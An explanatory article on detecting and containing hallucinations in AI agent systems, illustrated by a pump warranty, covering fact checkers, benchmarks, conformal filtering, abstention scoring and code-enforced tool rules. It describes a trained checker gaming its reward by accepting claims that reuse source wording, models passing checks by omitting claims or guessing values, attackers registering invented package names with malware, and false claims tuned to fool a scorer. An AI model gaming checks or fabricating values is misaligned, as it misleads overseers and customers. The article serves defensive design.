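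Looking up each case would catch only some of these errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a breakdown of 3,609 errors compiled by the company LawDistrict: 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Code can also find most false quotations by searching the opinion for the quoted words, so with access to the full text, it could in principle catch about 73% of the errors. Misrepresentations of real cases are harder to catch, because somebody has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

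The text of a cited decision has to come from the court or a publisher, never from the agent or its user. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in Charlotin's database, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

### When the name exists but the check is wrong

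A check that a name exists can still accept a meaningless one. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of packages for the language Go, found that its check had accepted the placeholder "your package name". It also found that over half of the github.com package addresses that models generated were invented.

A registry, or a saved copy of one, can be out of date. Churilov first used lists from 2025 and later discovered that 161 supposedly invented names belonged to packages that already existed when the models generated the names. An old list can also let an error through if it still contains a product that the manufacturer has withdrawn.

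For the revised study, Churilov queried each live registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if every answer was a definite "not found". Timeouts and server errors counted as unknown. An agent answering a customer can't wait 12 hours, but it can keep "unknown" separate from "absent", so that it doesn't label real products as hallucinations when the registry is briefly down.

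An invented package name is most dangerous when an attacker has since registered it. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. These numbers are small, but a single installation can compromise a system.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a classifier that also uses a package's metadata. The classifier flagged 179 names that models had recommended. Half of them were on PyPI, so a plain existence check would have accepted those, but they were not necessarily attacks. The flagged names include `taskgraph`, which belongs to a Mozilla project, and `pil`, which resembles the name of the well-known image library Pillow.

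One defence is an approved list of packages that somebody has reviewed. Spracklen and colleagues consider this more effective than checking against the whole registry, but blunt and in constant need of updating. The check will wrongly flag a good new package until someone adds it to the list. *PackMonitor* (2026) moves the check into decoding to try to prevent invented names altogether. Even if that works perfectly, the model can still choose a real package that is wrong for the task.

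Pinning helps with packages that change after approval. The project records the exact version and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and installation fails if the file doesn't match. Pinning gives no protection if the file was already malicious when it was pinned.

The most general response is to check a reference's content as well as its existence. For a package, this means looking at its publisher, its age and any record of malware. For a court case or a scientific paper, the names, date and title in the citation should match the entry, since an invented reference can use a real identifying number that belongs to something else. A court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

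### Records, calculations and tests

A record lookup is the strongest of these checks for a fact like the pump's warranty, but it is only as accurate as the record. If the manufacturer extended the warranty last month and nobody updated the database, the check will reject the correct answer. The query must also include the country or date of purchase if the warranty period depends on them. Numbers and codes are easier to compare than free text, though the program must still treat 24 months and two years as equal.

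In recalculation, code repeats the arithmetic and compares the results, allowing for rounding. If the quote agent offers three pumps at $400 each with a 10% discount, the total should be $1,080. The inputs need checking first, as with the 2029 expiry date. Code would reject GPT-4's 13 × 745 = 9677 from the snowballing experiment, because the product is 9685. That refutes GPT-4's reason for saying 9677 is not prime, but proving that it is prime takes a separate calculation.

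A test of an agent's code runs it on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. The expected result should come from a person or a trusted record, because an agent working from the mistaken five-year warranty may write both a function that adds five years and a test that expects five, and the test will pass. The code should run in an isolated environment, and only after the package checks, because just installing a package can execute an attacker's code.

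Tests can also reveal damage that an existence check misses. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained the model DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on examples without invented packages, its rate of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%. But the share of standard programming problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### What to do when a check fails

When an output fails a check, the system can retry, use a fallback or stop, and the choice should depend on why the output failed. A missing bracket or a word in a number field is worth a retry, with an error message that names the field and the problem, because the model already has the information it needs to fix the error.

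If the warranty disagrees with the record, asking the agent again is of little use. The program can insert the record's figure of 2 years itself, or use a standard reply that sends the customer to a person. It must also discard anything the agent derived from its figure of 5 years, such as a promise of free repairs in year four. If the registry didn't respond, the program should repeat the lookup and leave the answer unchanged. If no reliable source is available, the program should stop, and other controls must then prevent the agent from acting.

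Retrying without new information achieves little. Spracklen and colleagues had two models judge whether the packages they had suggested were valid and try again up to five times. This lowered the rate of invented package names from 16.14% to 13.04% for DeepSeek, but only from 26.28% to 25.51% for CodeLlama, which tended to call most packages valid.

Unlimited retries do more harm than good when the agent is guessing. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being false but passing the checks, and an 85% chance of failing them. The system accepts a false answer 10% of the time with one attempt, 25.7% with three, and 66.7% with no limit. Unlimited retries also raise the rate of correct answers from 5% to 33.3%, but they do so by replacing refusals with answers that are twice as likely to be false as true.

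This assumes that the attempts are independent, and error messages can make matters worse because each one becomes part of the model's input. After "must be 1, 2 or 3", the model will most likely give one of those numbers, whether or not it has any evidence for it. After "package not found", it will most likely give another plausible name, which an attacker may have registered.

A model can also pass a check by leaving things out. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) tested a prompt meant to reduce invented packages, and the total number of packages GPT-4o-mini named fell from 1,925 to 1,398. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a court case described by Vaquill, the fake citations were removed from a filing but the statements of law they were supposed to support remained. The court held that this was not a correction. If a citation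 fails a check, the claim that depends on it needs another source or has to be removed.

One or two retries are a sensible limit for most systems, and each new output has to go through every check again. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who asked Claude to correct fabricated quotations that a law clerk had found in his first draft, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000.

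The schema should also let the agent report that it couldn't find a value. If `warranty_years` must contain a number, an agent that can't find the warranty has to make up a number to pass the first check. Allowing `null`, JSON's marker for a missing value, lets the agent leave the field unanswered, and the program can then look up the answer or pass the question to a person.

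## Checking claims against evidence

Code can compare a `warranty_years` field with a database, but a reply to a customer is prose, so a checker first has to work out what the reply claims and then judge whether a source supports each claim. Both steps usually need a language model or a smaller trained model, and these models also make mistakes.

An agent's claims still need checking even when it has been given the right document beforehand. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models hallucinate when summarising a supplied document. In October 2026, the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

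### From a reply to a verdict

Suppose a customer asks about a pump called the P20, and the reply agent drafts two sentences: "The P20 has a stainless-steel casing and comes with a five-year warranty. It covers parts and labour, so we would repair a failure in year four free of charge."

The checker starts by splitting the draft into claims. In Jamshidi and colleagues' method, a language model first proposes the claims, then fixed rules remove duplicates, complete unfinished clauses, replace pronouns with names and drop fragments that state no fact. Because the checker looks at each claim alone, it can't verify "It covers parts and labour" unless "it" is replaced with "the P20's warranty".

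| Claim | Entry in the P20's product record | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The P20 has a stainless-steel casing | None on the casing | Silent | Look elsewhere or remove |
| The P20 has a five-year warranty | 2 years | Contradicted | Change to two years |
| The P20's warranty covers parts and labour | Parts and labour | Supported | Keep |
| The manufacturer repairs a P20 free of charge in year four | 2 years | Contradicted | Remove |

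A bad split can hide the error. Suppose the splitter returns "The P20 comes with a warranty", "The P20's warranty covers parts and labour" and "The manufacturer makes free repairs under warranty". The record supports all three, so the checker approves the reply without testing the number five. Another bad split keeps the number but loses the name, as in "The pump has a five-year warranty". A search may then find a different pump that has a five-year warranty. A simple safeguard is to have code confirm that every number, date and product name in the draft appears in at least one claim.

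The size of the claims also affects the result. GauntletScore, a commercial checker, breaks claims into parts and asks several models about them. Hobbs and Hinson compared it with one of those models judging each text whole. On summaries of long news articles, GauntletScore was right about 15 texts that the single model got wrong, in eight cases because reading one sentence at a time isolated a single wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, however, it rejected 29% of the supported ones, often over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail, while the single model rejected 12%. These explanations are tentative because AI agents read the sampled errors and no person checked their work.

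Next, the checker needs evidence for each claim. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a search supplies five sentences per claim. The judging model must use only those sentences and pay attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately". For the P20, the search should use the product number, because a search for similar wording would favour pages containing "five-year warranty", which probably describe other products.

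The judge then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Models easily confuse the last two. For example, nobody recorded that the P20's casing is stainless steel, but it may well be. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a prompt that allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Without this rule, a model tends to treat missing evidence as a refutation and so labels too many claims false.

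Large databases make the judgment harder still. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims about 80 real databases, where the evidence could be spread over several tables and millions of records. More than half of the models scored below 55% accuracy, and many had trouble abstaining when the evidence couldn't settle a claim. A model can check a claim about one warranty record by reading it, but to check "Fewer than 1% of P20s fail under warranty" it has to write a correct database query.

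Finally, the system accepts, revises or rejects each claim. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, measured the effect of one round of revision, using a checker that compares declared record numbers, names, figures and claim types with structured data. The share of claims that passed rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet's revised outputs contained on average 0.47 fewer verified claims each, so customers would have received less verified information despite the higher pass rate. A second round did not clearly improve Sonnet's results.

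### Support is different from truth

The checker caught the warranty error because it had the product record. If it had checked against the shared memory instead, it would have found the lookup agent's note, which wrongly gives the warranty as five years, and approved both the claim and the free repair in year four. Both verdicts would be correct in the sense that the note supports the claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, define correctness in a way that makes this limit clear. An output y counts as correct if a reference y* entails it, meaning that y must be true if y* is:

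y* ⇒ y

The reference can be one document, the relevant Wikipedia pages or everything a Google search can reach. The definition does not require y* to be true.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer in which Westlaw's research tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Comparing the answer with the rules would reveal the error. In another example, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The *Casey* opinion contains that standard, so a checker with only that opinion would approve the answer even though the standard is no longer good law.

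The distinction matters most in a cascade, because one agent's output becomes the next agent's evidence. A chatbot usually answers from documents written by people, whose mistakes have little to do with its own, but the reply agent works from another agent's note. If it copies an error from that note faithfully, a support check will pass the error every time, so an agent that sticks closely to its sources will pass more reliably than a careless one. The system might then save the reply with a label such as "verified", which would give the quote agent even less reason to reject the figure.

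The checker should take its evidence from records that the agents can't write to. If the only evidence available is a stored note, the checker can use the note's provenance to find the original document. A note with no traceable source should count as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim, however clearly it is worded. A web search may not provide independent evidence either. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the false articles that agents found on the web came from other agents.

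### How accurate are the checkers?

FActScore, introduced in 2023, breaks a generated text, such as a biography, into small facts and tests each against a chosen knowledge source. SAFE, from 2024, uses Google Search results as evidence. MiniCheck, also from 2024, made such checks cheaper by using a small model that matched GPT-4 at judging whether claims were supported. Its developers trained the model on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that a later seven-billion-parameter version was trained on 14,000 examples from an existing dataset and 21,000 generated by Llama 3.1 405B.

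The MiniCheck researchers also assembled LLM-AggreFact, now a standard benchmark for this task. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a document and a human label of supported or unsupported. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught)

Progress since MiniCheck has been slow. MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter version scores 77.4%, and the best average on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026 was 79.45%. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, with a 95% interval of 78.47% to 80.53%, so it is level with the leader. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore and keep its engine closed, but they have published its predictions so that others can check the score.

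Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive mistakes in crowd workers' labels from earlier factuality studies, and decided to label their own data. The labels in LLM-AggreFact are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

The average hides large differences between datasets. These are GauntletScore's error rates on six of the 11, where a miss means accepting a claim that the document doesn't support, whether or not the claim is true:

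| Source of the claims | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on retrieved text (RAGTruth) | 9.2% | 15.1% |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| Chains of reasoning (REVEAL) | 14.7% | 4.0% |
| Wikipedia (WiCE) | 7.3% | 28.8% |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Summaries of long news articles (AggreFact-CNN) | 42.1% | 5.0% |
| Mean of all 11 datasets | 22.8% | 18.1% |

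Based on the average, a GauntletScore user would expect to miss about a quarter of unsupported claims, but they might miss four in ten when checking long summaries that are mostly right. The higher rate is uncertain because the news summaries include only 57 unsupported texts.

A checker's accuracy can drop sharply on a new subject. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that MiniCheck-7B scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact but 50.0% on scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, no better than accepting every claim. The ThinknCheck model, which has only one billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before each verdict, scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact and 64.7% on SciFact. A version trained without the reasoning scored 57.5% on LLM-AggreFact.

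*ThinknCheck* also describes a training method that rewarded correct verdicts and the right format. Under this method, the model drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's wording. Such a checker might read "The five-year warranty covers the P30 but not the P20" and accept the claim that the P20 has a five-year warranty. This flaw is especially dangerous when agents copy phrases from one another.

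A manufacturer should test a checker on replies from its own system before relying on a benchmark score. If the checker is a language model, some of those replies can also improve it by serving as worked examples in its prompt. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, which compared 13 checkers on examples from 14 benchmarks, adding a few worked examples significantly improved the language models' verdicts. Long warranty documents need separate tests because some checkers can read only a short passage at a time and, as *Verify with Caution* (2025) notes, have to split documents into chunks. An exclusion on page nine may then end up in a different chunk from the warranty on page one.

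### Checking an agent's intermediate steps

An agent can make the error before it writes a reply. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) separates planning, tool-use and perception hallucinations, any of which could produce the five-year warranty. In a planning hallucination, the agent might assume without evidence that every pump comes with extended cover. In a tool-use hallucination, it might look up the wrong product number, and in a perception hallucination, it might retrieve the right record but misreport it.

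Comparing the agent's note with the record it retrieved will catch the misreported figure but not the wrong product number, so the checker also has to compare the tool's input with the customer's order.

*AgentHallu* (2026) tests whether checkers can find the step where a hallucination began. It excludes runs that never completed the task, runs with only one or two valid steps, and runs on which all four model judges agreed. The remaining runs are deliberately difficult, so a checker's score on AgentHallu will probably understate its performance on ordinary runs.

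*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of industrial agents, defines a detector that flags a whole run if any step contains a hallucination. This rule is sensible for finding errors, but it makes false alarms more likely as runs get longer. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 65% of error-free runs with ten steps. A system that checks every step therefore needs either a much lower false-alarm rate than one that checks only the final reply, or an easy way to resolve each flag.

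### Legal research tools that cite their sources

Legal research tools retrieve cases and statutes, write an answer and cite what they found. Some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested three such tools on more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or a false claim that a source supported something.

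The three legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions, either failing to address the question or citing no source. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval helped, but a citation did not guarantee that the source supported the answer.

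These numbers are now poor evidence about the products lawyers can buy. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study outdated and argues that legal tools have improved greatly, though it finds that most vendors have stopped promising zero hallucinations. Vaquill, a competitor of both companies, describes an October 2025 benchmark by the firm Vals AI. Legal and general AI tools scored within about four points of each other and about seven points above a group of lawyers, but Westlaw and Lexis declined to take part.

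On April 3, 2026, a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* One brief can't establish an error rate, and without an independent test of the current Westlaw and Lexis products, nobody outside the companies knows how far the old rates have fallen.

### How many errors get through

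The number of errors that pass a checker also depends on the base rate, the share of unchecked claims that are false. Suppose the pump maker's agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so about 70% of its 135 flags are false alarms. Of the 865 claims it passes, 10 (1.2%) are false.

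Many checkers produce a score for each claim, and the designer chooses the threshold for accepting it. With invented but plausible rates for a lenient and a strict setting, the same 1,000 claims might give these results:

| Threshold | False claims caught (of 50) | True claims rejected (of 950) | Total flagged | False claims among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 38 | 68 | 20 of 932 (2.1%) |
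| Middle | 40 | 95 | 135 | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| Strict | 45 | 228 | 273 | 5 of 727 (0.7%) |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting catches ten more errors and rejects 57 more true claims, or about six for each error. Moving from middle to strict rejects about 27 true claims for each additional error caught. That may be acceptable if code can settle a flagged claim by looking up a record, but probably not if a person has to read all 273 flagged claims. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms lead reviewers to ignore the checker.

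Their measurements show a similar trade-off between two real systems. One of GauntletScore's models, used alone, caught 66.6% of unsupported claims on average and wrongly rejected 10.9% of supported ones. The full engine caught 77.2% of unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 18.1% of supported ones. If these rates applied to the 1,000 claims, the single model would flag 137 and let 17 false ones through, while the engine would flag 211 and let 11 through.

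An added rule can also be no better than chance at finding unsupported claims. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the test, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. The benchmark has about 3.5 supported claims for every unsupported one, so random rejections would have produced nearly the same ratio. Comparing numbers works well in a database field with a known meaning, but in prose the checker has to identify which numbers refer to the same thing.

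The same checker lets more errors through when more of the claims it receives are false. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false, the middle setting would pass 760 claims, 40 of them false (5.3%). The share of false claims in the input can rise when agents build on earlier mistakes.

Storing the claims exposes later tasks to the remaining errors. If the 865 claims that passed the original check go into memory and a later task draws 20 of them at random, there is about a 21% chance that at least one of the 20 is false. A second check could lower this chance, but it would help less if it missed the same false claims as the first.

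### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, sets the threshold so that a chosen share of outputs, such as 90%, will contain no unsupported claim. It works as follows:

1. Collect n questions with the model's answers. Split each answer into claims and give each claim a confidence score. People then label every claim as supported or unsupported by the reference.
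2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim.
3. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest, and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable share of outputs with an error.
4. In each new answer, remove the claims that score below the chosen threshold and join the rest into a text.

The guarantee is then:

P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α

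With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, the method ranks the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the 90th. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new answer is like the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its threshold is no higher than the chosen one, in which case the filter removes everything unsupported.

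"Like the old ones" means that the answers are exchangeable, so shuffling them, with the new one included, wouldn't change the probability of what we see. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then has to remove more. If the P20's false five-year claim scores 0.9 and the true claim about parts and labour scores 0.6, any threshold that removes the false claim also removes the true one.

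Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by sampling five more answers and counting how often it reappeared, then removed low-scoring claims. For short biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of answers with no unsupported claim from about 25% to about 80%. Removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points on questions from Google users, and removing 10% raised it by about the same amount on mathematics. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, filtering kept his newspaper career but removed his date of birth and award nominations.

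The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled answers and new questions. When the researchers redrew the labelled set many times, the measured share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A manufacturer has only one labelled set, so its share could fall well below the target. The method could also meet its target overall while doing badly on rare pumps. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) addresses this second problem by extending the guarantee to groups of prompts, such as those on different topics.

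Removing claims one by one can also break an argument. A filter might delete "The customer bought the pump in 2024" and keep "The warranty therefore ends in 2026". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual.

A cascade undermines exchangeability because the agents change their own inputs. Suppose the manufacturer labels its answers in January, when the shared memory is clean. By March, the memory contains the five-year note, and every reply about the P20 draws on it. These replies differ from the January ones and also share one mistake. The scores may be misleading too, because an agent that reads the note will answer "five years" in every sample, making the false claim look very reliable.

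Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, with a significant drop on mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target with Qwen, but they removed many more true claims to do so, and their results differed with other models.

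The researchers then replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano rewrote each claim until it judged the mistake to be one it might have made itself. As the proportion of false claims rose, the share of error-free answers fell sharply below the target. An attacker who can test false claims against the scorer could likewise submit only the ones that score well. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the target, but the threshold became so strict that many more answers ended up empty.

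Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat prompted language models at scoring claims. Chen and colleagues put the reduction in computation at more than a hundredfold. Their estimates for a single call imply a reduction of about 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b, so the larger figure may depend on scoring each claim several times. Either reduction makes it more practical to check every message between agents.

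Even when the guarantee holds, it covers one output at a time. If a task depends on ten outputs, and each independently has a 90% chance of being error-free, all ten will be error-free only 35% of the time. Reaching 90% for the whole task would require a target of about 99% for each output. At high targets, the filter keeps few true claims and often returns nothing.

An empty answer counts as error-free under the guarantee, so a filter can meet its target by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how often an answer keeps at least one claim and how often it still contains enough to answer the question. The second measure is the important one for the pump maker. If the filter removes the warranty period from a reply but keeps the claim about the stainless-steel casing, the reply may be free of errors, but the customer still doesn't know how long the warranty lasts.

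## Limiting what an agent may do with unverified information

Behavioural constraints limit what an agent may say, store or do with an unconfirmed claim. They deal with cases where a filter removes a doubtful warranty period and leaves the customer without an answer, or where a checker misses the error and lets the promise of five years through. For example, the pump maker could let the reply agent say that it doesn't know the P20's warranty, but block every quote until a program has found the warranty in the product database.

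OWASP doesn't define the term, but some of its other advice would qualify. Its memory playbook, the only one of six that it assigns to this threat, tells designers to keep "low-trust inputs" out of an agent's decisions. Its tool playbook calls for a user's explicit approval before an agent runs financial, medical or administrative functions. OWASP doesn't list cascading hallucination among the threats the tool playbook addresses, although a false warranty becomes most expensive when an agent uses a tool to put it in a quote.

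### Requests, habits and enforced rules

A manufacturer can request a limit in the prompt, train it into the model, or enforce it with code outside the model. Only code fits the strict definition of a behavioural constraint, because requests and training merely change what the model is likely to propose.

An instruction such as "Never quote a warranty you haven't verified" takes a minute to write, can cover situations that no programmer listed, and may work well. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test with 50 questions, some of which the models should have declined. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered any of those. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding a gate to the instruction reduced such answers from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question.

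Still, a true error rate of almost 6% could produce no errors in 50 questions. The model also has to judge whether the request applies. For example, a quote agent that has read "five-year warranty" in the shared memory may treat the note as verification and issue the quote.

Training can make a model cautious without a reminder in every prompt, but that caution may depend on details of the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its confidence exceeded a level stated in the prompt. At 75%, a level not used in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered 93–94%. A version trained on four confidence levels instead of two followed the stated level better, but it still answered 93% of questions when the same request for brevity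 was added. Moon tested one training method on a small model, so other trained habits may be less fragile, but a manufacturer should test them with the prompts it actually uses.

Code can guarantee that a tool call runs only if a certain condition is met, such as the warranty in a quote matching the product record. This guarantee holds even if the prompt or model changes, provided that every route to the tool passes through the code and the code can test the condition. Code can't test whether a reply is misleading, so the manufacturer still needs prompts and training for the many cases that it can't write down as rules.

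### When declining pays off

Most tests of language models reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and scoring the answers as follows:

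- A right answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points.

If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, turns this into p − t. The expected score is therefore above zero exactly when p is greater than t, and otherwise the model does at least as well by declining. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but one that is 70% sure should decline, because 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 has 3.)

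A company can also work out the threshold from its costs. If a wrong answer costs L times as much as a right one is worth, the threshold t is L/(1 + L). Suppose a right answer about a warranty saves the pump maker $10 in staff time and a wrong one costs $300 in free repairs. L is then 30, and the agent should answer only if its confidence is above 96.8%. For a question about which leaflet to send, where a mistake costs only $10, the threshold drops to 50%, so one agent may need several thresholds.

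Declining to answer can greatly reduce errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, both models would have scored well below zero, which is the score a program would get by declining every question.

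### How well models know when to decline

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way of declining on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The test used 4,326 questions. The published scores subtract a point for each error, which makes it possible to work out the share of wrong answers:

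| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Every model lost some right answers, from 3 points for Claude to 13 for Grok. Gemini had the least favourable trade-off, avoiding about two errors for each right answer it lost. Even this is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is true of warranties.

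Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1 and no consistency check, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering many questions they should have declined.

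Smaller models may respond to the wording of the rule but not to the number in it. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When also instructed to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

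This caution reduced the number of correct answers from about 47 in 100 questions, when the models had to answer everything, to about six with the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5. Moon got much better results by moving the decision out of the prompt. The model first answered the question, then judged in a new session whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgments into probabilities, and code compared each probability with the threshold. At t = 0.5, the system answered 46 in 100 questions and got about 32 right. At t = 0.75, it answered 17 and got about 14 right.

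The conversion didn't always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another at t = 0.75, the system scored worse than if it had declined every question. A manufacturer would therefore need labelled questions about its own products, and new ones when the products change.

Moon's results also suggest giving the agent a separate field for declining to answer. In three of the four model families, nearly all refusals lacked a standard phrase such as "I abstain" in the first sentence, so code that searched for such phrases missed nearly all of them. An agent system that made the same mistake could treat "I have no record of a five-year warranty" as an answer of five years.

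Having an agent decline to answer when its confidence is low works best if the model lacks information. It offers little protection once a false statement is in the input, because the agent will then repeat that statement consistently. The system must therefore record where a statement came from, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Marking values as verified or unverified

A program can attach a label to each value that an agent might act on. The label should record what the program has established, and the agent must not be able to change it. The following rules would be enough for the pump maker:

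- Anything a model writes is unverified.
- A value becomes verified only when code has matched it with an approved record. The program saves the product number, the record's version and the time along with the value.
- A value calculated from an unverified value is also unverified, so an expiry date of 2029 gets the same label as the five-year warranty behind it.
- A verified value becomes unverified again when the record changes.

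The system has to store the label outside the text that the model reads and writes. If the note says "five years (unverified)", the reply agent may leave out "(unverified)" when it rewrites the sentence, and the quote agent will then see a plain statement. Storing the label separately avoids this, because a rewritten sentence counts as new model output and starts as unverified.

Next, the designers list the tools that may not receive unverified values. These should include any tool that commits money, contacts someone outside the company or changes a record. Tools that only look things up can still accept unverified values, since the agent may need them to verify the value. Shared memory needs separate rules for what may be written to it.

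Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing such limits. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the condition under which it applies) and an enforcement (what the program does). In their example, an agent that is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family must wait for the user's confirmation. A rule for the pump maker could look like this:

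```
rule @quote_warranty
trigger IssueQuote
check
    !warranty_matches_record
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule stops a quote whose warranty doesn't match the record. The manufacturer has to write the function `warranty_matches_record` in ordinary code. It takes the product number from the customer's order, fetches the record and returns "true" only if the record exists and gives the same warranty as the quote. For the P20, it would compare 5 with 2 and return "false". It also returns "false" if the database is down, so the quote has to wait.

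Instead of `stop`, an AgentSpec rule can prompt the user, carry out a different action or have a language model re-examine the situation. Re-examination would be a poor choice here because the decision would again depend on the model's judgment.

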